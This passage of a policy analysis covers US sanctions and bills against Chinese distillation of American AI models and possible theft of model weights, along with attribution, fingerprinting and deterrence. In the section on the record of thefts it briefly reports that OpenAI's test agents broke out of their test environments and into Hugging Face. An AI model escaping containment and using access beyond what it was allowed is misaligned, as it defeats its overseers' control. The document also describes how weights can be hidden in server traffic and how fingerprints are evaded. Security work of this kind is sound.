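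Two bills in Congress would avoid the trade secret question: the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, and the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. Both define a "model extraction attack" as unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. Using fraudulent credentials would meet the definition, and so would simply breaching terms that specifically prohibit such training. The government could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the questions.

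| | H.R. 8283, as introduced | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The government must assess within 180 days who has carried out attacks or supplied false accounts, and publish a list of attackers | The same |
| Entity List | A committee must vote on whether to add a company | The Commerce Department must add every company identified, and subsidiaries it owns by half or more |
| Blocking | The President may impose it | The President must impose it |
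| Way out | None needed, since the penalties are discretionary | The President may waive either penalty after certifying to Congress that this is in the national interest |

Under H.R. 8283, the vote on the Entity List covers only attacks that take place after the first assessment is complete, so the campaigns of 2024 to 2026 would not trigger one. The power to block applies regardless of when the attack took place.

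The Senate's version would be hard to apply quietly. The security agencies have already named six companies in their advisory, and an assessment that cleared them would contradict it. If the assessment didn't clear them, the President would have to block Alibaba, a huge company with many American shareholders, or explain to Congress why not. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which shares an author with the phased plan, defends the House's "may" because a president who can delay a penalty has something to bargain with. The BLADE Act's waiver preserves some of that bargaining power, but using it would be politically harder.

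IAPS also wants H.R. 8283 to settle the trade secret question. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a follow-up memo IAPS wrote before President Trump's visit to China in May, proposes that Congress deem the identified companies to have engaged in "activity connected to the significant theft of trade secrets". This is meant to make PAIPA sanctions available, but PAIPA refers to engaging in or benefiting from theft, so whether activity "connected to" theft qualifies might be disputed.

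Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 in April, after moving the main responsibility from the State Department to Commerce. The BLADE Act has four sponsors from both parties, but there is no public sign that it has advanced since it was introduced.

The annual defense bill offered H.R. 8283 a faster route. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. But congressional leaders reached a deal to attach three chip export bills, and neither distillation bill is among them. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and cosponsors the BLADE Act, agreed to the deal on December 3, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell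 Chip Sales to China*. The full text was due within days and could still include distillation provisions.

### Objections from researchers, businesses and critics of the labs

It is uncertain how much distillation helps. IAPS acknowledges that a teacher's outputs do not always improve the student, and that they may do little for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. DeepSeek's reported use of Claude as a grader suggests that they can help there too. IAPS argues that the copying is large-scale theft whatever its present benefit, and that the government should act as a precaution. This is a reasonable argument for better defenses or a new law, but a weaker one for using PAIPA, which requires the government to find a significant threat. The size of that threat depends on how much the copying helps. Just Security's second article, published after the April memorandum,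 still argued that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular developer.

Critics also accuse the American labs of hypocrisy because the labs trained their own models on text from the internet, often without permission. Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security responds that copyright owners can sue American labs in American courts, that the Chinese campaigns relied on tens of thousands of false accounts, and that the government has a security interest because Chinese military buyers use DeepSeek's models. That security interest is a good reason for export controls, but it gives weaker support to a trade secret case, which depends on the labs' claim to own what Chinese companies took.

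Chen and Li report that China's commerce ministry also says many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The comparison is weak where the Chinese developer released its model under a license that permits distillation.

American businesses could suffer more directly. Moonshot's K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. SiliconANGLE reports that Chinese models are increasingly popular with US companies because they cost much less. Nearly 200 American start-ups have urged the government not to cut off access, according to Chen and Li. *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, also pushed back after Bessent's threat.

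If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, an American company could no longer pay it for access to K3. It is less clear what would happen to a company that had already downloaded the weights and ran them on its own machines without paying anyone. Just Security concedes that blocking would raise "hard questions" for such firms and says that the government should prepare general licenses and wind-down periods. Those would reduce the harm, but a license broad enough to protect every user would also let K3 keep spreading, and blocking cannot recall copies already downloaded.

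### Retaliation and the delayed listings

In September, China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. American labs sell little in China, so an article in Just Security predicts that any serious retaliation would involve critical minerals. The United States has hardly any capacity to separate heavy rare earths, and China has restricted mineral exports before. The article recommends tying each penalty to documented conduct, stating how a company can get it lifted, and preparing for a mineral cutoff. Preparation would help most, but building separation plants takes longer than issuing a sanctions order.

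The administration has already delayed a milder measure than sanctions. In 2025, an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. The committee acted before Anthropic published its numbers, and the officials' case against DeepSeek included its alleged support for China's military and intelligence services. When Bessent threatened sanctions in July, the government had therefore already chosen not to use an approved export control against one of the accused companies, and better evidence of distillation would not remove the concern about tensions with Beijing.

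As of mid-October, the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The PAIPA designations of October 19 covered Ding's start-up and its investor but none of the six developers in the advisory. By early December, no sanctions on any of the six for distillation had become public.

One of the six, Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), was on the Entity List before the accusations began. The Commerce Department added it in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. The security agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens (word fragments) from GPT-5.5. If they are right, a listing that restricts a company's access to American chips does not by itself stop it from copying American models.

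## What sanctions could do about stolen weights

Stolen weights would make a stronger trade secret case than copied outputs, because the developer of a closed model withholds them even from paying customers. The weights are also easy to carry, since a trillion of them stored at one byte each take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

### The record so far

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). No confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since. Williams sold exploits and Ding took design documents, not weights. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed several earlier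 signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

Model weights have leaked at least twice after the developer gave copies to outsiders. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, and in 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer posted a version of one of the French developer's models.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. A hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), the company told its staff and board that April but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to have no government ties. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach shows a need for stronger rules on sharing information about such incidents.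 The public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible only when OpenAI said so, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

### Proposals for deterring weight theft

Most proposals treat weights as part of a larger problem. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (November 30, 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued that Washington must take responsibility for securing frontier labs and not leave it to the companies as a business decision. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts and officials ranked possible measures to protect AI. They ranked a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important.

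Both distillation bills, H.R. 8283 in the U.S. Congress and the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), include weights among the "model capabilities" that foreigners acquire through model extraction attacks. However, they do so in introductory statements, and a thief who ran the stolen model unchanged could argue that they had not committed an attack as the bills define it, because they had not built or improved another model.

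A bill from November 2025 is better suited to weights stolen by hacking. The U.S. Congress' *Cyber Deterrence and Response Act of 2025* (2025), or H.R. 6309, would require the President to sanction those behind state-sponsored hacking that significantly threatens the United States, including significant theft of trade secrets. It would cover agencies of foreign governments as well as people and companies, and would allow further penalties against a government that aided or directed the hacking.

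### Four hypothetical thefts

If an intelligence service breaks into a lab and keeps the weights for its own use, such as finding flaws in foreign software, the theft clause of EO 13694 fits poorly because it requires an aim of commercial advantage or private gain. The Treasury would instead have to use the clause on unauthorized access and show a significant threat. PAIPA has no purpose requirement, but it applies to "foreign persons", and the government would have to argue that a state agency is one. H.R. 6309 would settle that question, but, like EO 13694, it appears to require a commercial purpose for trade secret theft.

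Sanctions would barely hurt a foreign intelligence service, which does not need American banks. Its contractors are more exposed if they have ordinary businesses, as Zhou Shuai did. The United States also spies on foreign computers, so it has a reason not to impose sanctions for espionage alone.

If an insider who takes the weights to a foreign start-up is an American citizen or permanent resident, neither the order nor PAIPA applies to them. Prosecutors can still charge the insider, and the government can still sanction the start-up. Under the order, it must show that the company knew the weights were stolen when it received them. Under PAIPA, it must show that the company benefited from the theft. If the insider founded the company, its knowledge should be easy to prove. The benefit should also be easy to prove, because a company that runs a stolen model gains far more directly than Zhisuan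 did from design documents.

Sanctions would hurt a start-up that wanted American investors or customers. One with only local funding could close and reopen under another name, keeping the stolen weights. The Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, might do more than blocking sanctions in this case, because serving a frontier model to many customers takes a lot of chips.

Operation Zero is a close precedent for sanctioning a broker who resells the weights. The government would have to show that the broker had the real weights, since some sellers would be offering fakes. Proving that the broker knew they were stolen would be easier, because nobody lawfully offers a closed model's weights on a black market. Blocking the broker would deter buyers who do business with the United States, which might lower the price, but other buyers could carry on. A broker also has a reason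 to limit copies, because scarcity keeps the price up. Penalizing the broker doesn't stop a buyer who already has the file from copying it.

The last case is a company that knowingly deploys a model built on stolen weights. The receipt clause of EO 13694 covers using stolen information as well as receiving it. A fine-tuned version of the stolen model (one trained a little further) still consists mostly of the stolen weights. If the company instead ran the stolen model privately and trained a new model on its answers, the new model would contain none of the stolen weights, but the company would still have used the stolen model and benefited from the theft.

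The government would have to prove that the company's model derives from the stolen one and that the company knew of the theft. If a spy agency had given the company the weights and lied about their origin, PAIPA would help the government, because its definition of "knowingly" includes what a person should have known. Sanctions could hurt most after this kind of theft, because a large technology company may have foreign customers, American shareholders and dollar accounts.

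All four cases also depend on the threat test. A likely future threat is enough, so the government need not wait for harm. Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-of-Its-Kind Sanctions* notes that it is uncertain how regulators will interpret a "significant threat". Theft of the newest frontier model would probably meet the test under any interpretation, but theft of a two-year-old model that free alternatives have overtaken might not.

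### Tracing a stolen model

Attribution means answering up to three questions: did someone take the weights, who was it, and does a particular model derive from them?

A lab can miss the theft itself because the servers that run a model hold its weights and send out data all day, so an intruder who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in that traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that a server's outputs are what the model should have produced. This is meant to stretch a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, which would give the lab time to notice. The check does not help if someone copies the file from storage. To detect that, the lab needs access logs and someone who reads them, and Google noticed Ding's main uploads only months afterwards.

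To identify a hacker, investigators compare the tools, servers and habits in one break-in with those in earlier ones. A careful intruder can mislead them by renting servers in another country or imitating another group. Unlike the two existing authorities, H.R. 6309 would require common standards of evidence and a stated level of confidence for each attribution, and would allow evidence from private security companies that met the standards. Even when investigators are confident who the hacker is, they may not know which company received the weights.

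Provenance tests try to connect the stolen weights to a model in use. One method is a planted fingerprint. Before any theft, the developer trains its model to give odd answers to a few secret questions, and later asks the suspect model the same questions. If an unrelated model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each odd answer, and the chances were independent, the probability of three accidental matches would be one in a billion.

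However, thieves can try to evade fingerprinting. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues bypassed all ten of the recent schemes they attacked while keeping the models useful. Bengio and colleagues say that making such marks withstand changes to the model is an open problem.

Another method needs no preparation but does need both sets of weights. A model's weights start as random numbers, and traces of them survive training, so two models with separate origins should not match more closely than chance allows. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Their tests also worked after long further training. A match would be strong evidence if the suspect company had released its weights, but a company hiding a theft would have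 good reason not to release them.

Investigators who can only send questions to the suspect model must compare its answers with the original's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) reports a test of this method on more than 600 models, many of them fine-tuned from others. The test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct. The largest models tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models.

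A test with those rates would be less useful in a search for a rare theft. Suppose a test catches 85 percent of derived models and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If investigators ran it on 1,000 models and only one came from the stolen weights, they should expect about ten false matches and would have a 15 percent chance of missing the real one. The test works better when investigators already have other evidence against a suspect. Distillation can also produce similar answers. Comparing the models' weights can help distinguish distillation from copying, because a distilled model normally starts from its own random weights.

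### When the threat of sanctions would deter

A thief who weighs costs and benefits will hold back if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that the United States identifies and sanctions the thief, L is the loss from sanctions and G is the gain from the theft. Suppose the lab notices half of all thefts, investigators trace half of those to the beneficiary, and the government then imposes sanctions 40 percent of the time. Then p is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 percent, and the loss must be more than ten times the gain.

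The table uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions, which is a rough guide to the gain.

| Thief or user | p | L | p × L | G | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | 10% | 20 | 2 | 500 | No |
| Insider's start-up | 20% | 200 | 40 | 300 | No |
| Broker | 20% | 30 | 6 | 50 | No |
| Large company | 10% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 500 | Yes |

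On these numbers, better detection alone could not deter the start-up, because even if sanctions were certain, they would cost it less than it gained. The threat of sanctions would deter the large company as long as p stayed above 2.5 percent. But p depends partly on L, because sanctions that cost a large company $20 billion would also hurt its American shareholders and customers and might provoke retaliation, which would make the government less likely to impose them. The administration has already held off on adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a milder penalty.

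The nearest test came in 2015. President Obama signed Executive Order 13694 in April, and by September his administration was openly considering sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. On September 25, during a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support hacking that steals intellectual property to give companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. The threat of sanctions apparently helped produce it, even though the Treasury had not sanctioned any Chinese companies over hacking.

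It is less clear that the threat changed behavior. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in successful break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of working from China. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, almost a year before Obama signed the order. FireEye also pointed to a reorganization of China's military and to greater public exposure of Chinese hacking. The charges American prosecutors brought against five Chinese military officers in May 2014 may also have contributed. Some of the fall may also reflect hackers becoming harder to detect, which would lower p without reducing theft.

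Despite the improvement, whatever its cause, the US Trade Representative concluded in March 2018 that China was still breaking into American companies' networks. That December, prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with hacking technology providers to reach their customers' data, and American officials said China had broken its promise. The episode is some evidence that a credible threat against companies with a lot to lose can get a government to negotiate. It gives little reason to expect that a threat made once will keep working, especially for weights, which a state may want for both military and commercial purposes.

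### Sanctions and security at the labs

Better security can deter theft by lowering q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or raising C, the cost of making it. The thief holds back when p × L + C is greater than q × G. A lab that cut q to 10 percent would lower the start-up's expected gain in the table from $300 million to $30 million, less than its expected loss of $40 million. This assumes that a failed attempt is as likely to bring sanctions as a successful one. EO 13694 covers attempts, but a failed theft may attract less attention. The intelligence service would still expect to gain $50 million against a loss of $2 million, so preventing theft by the service depends almost entirely on the lab's defenses.

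The think tank RAND has defined five security levels for AI labs, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* summarizes:

| Level | Whom it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hackers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of them |

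According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders (roughly SL3), while others have made no public commitment. They add that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets different security levels for different abilities. It recommends only level 2 for a model that gives some help with chemical or biological weapons, partly because higher levels would slow innovation. It recommends level 4 for a model that can automate AI research, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. A company that adopts level 4 alone gains little if a thief can get a similar model from a less careful rival.

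Sanctions are therefore weakest against state hackers, whom blocking hurts least and whom labs today are least able to stop. Some defenses could improve quickly, but Bengio and colleagues expect other improvements, such as securing hardware supply chains, to take years. A theft in the meantime would be permanent, because the government can freeze a bank account after the theft but cannot recall a copied file. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote that the theft of a powerful model could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond to an emergency, and urged the government to ensure protection before developers build such models.

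Sanctions also depend on the victim reporting the theft, because the government cannot punish a theft it never hears about. A lab that reports one may alarm customers and investors. It must also show that it took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret, which could expose embarrassing gaps in its security. Possible sanctions on a rival give the lab some reason to report, but they are uncertain and may come years later. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular government interviews with developers' employees and auditors inside the companies, so that detection would depend less on a company's willingness to report.

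Supporters of sanctions can reasonably argue that sanctions complement defenses. Logs that help a lab catch an intruder also provide evidence for a sanctions designation, and when defenses fail, sanctions can discourage companies from using the stolen weights. But officials can announce sanctions in a day and claim to have acted, while slow, expensive work on hardware and staff vetting is put off. This concern is weaker for commercial theft than for theft by states, since a designation costs the government little money and a lab is unlikely to cut its security budget just because the Treasury might punish the thief.

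The rankings in Gekker and colleagues partly support both views. A deterrence strategy came first for importance but was not among the six most cost-effective measures. Specifications for testing labs' defenses with simulated attacks came second for cost-effectiveness, though some of the authors work for a company that sells such tests. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. It would help labs stop thefts and give investigators more of the evidence that sanctions require.
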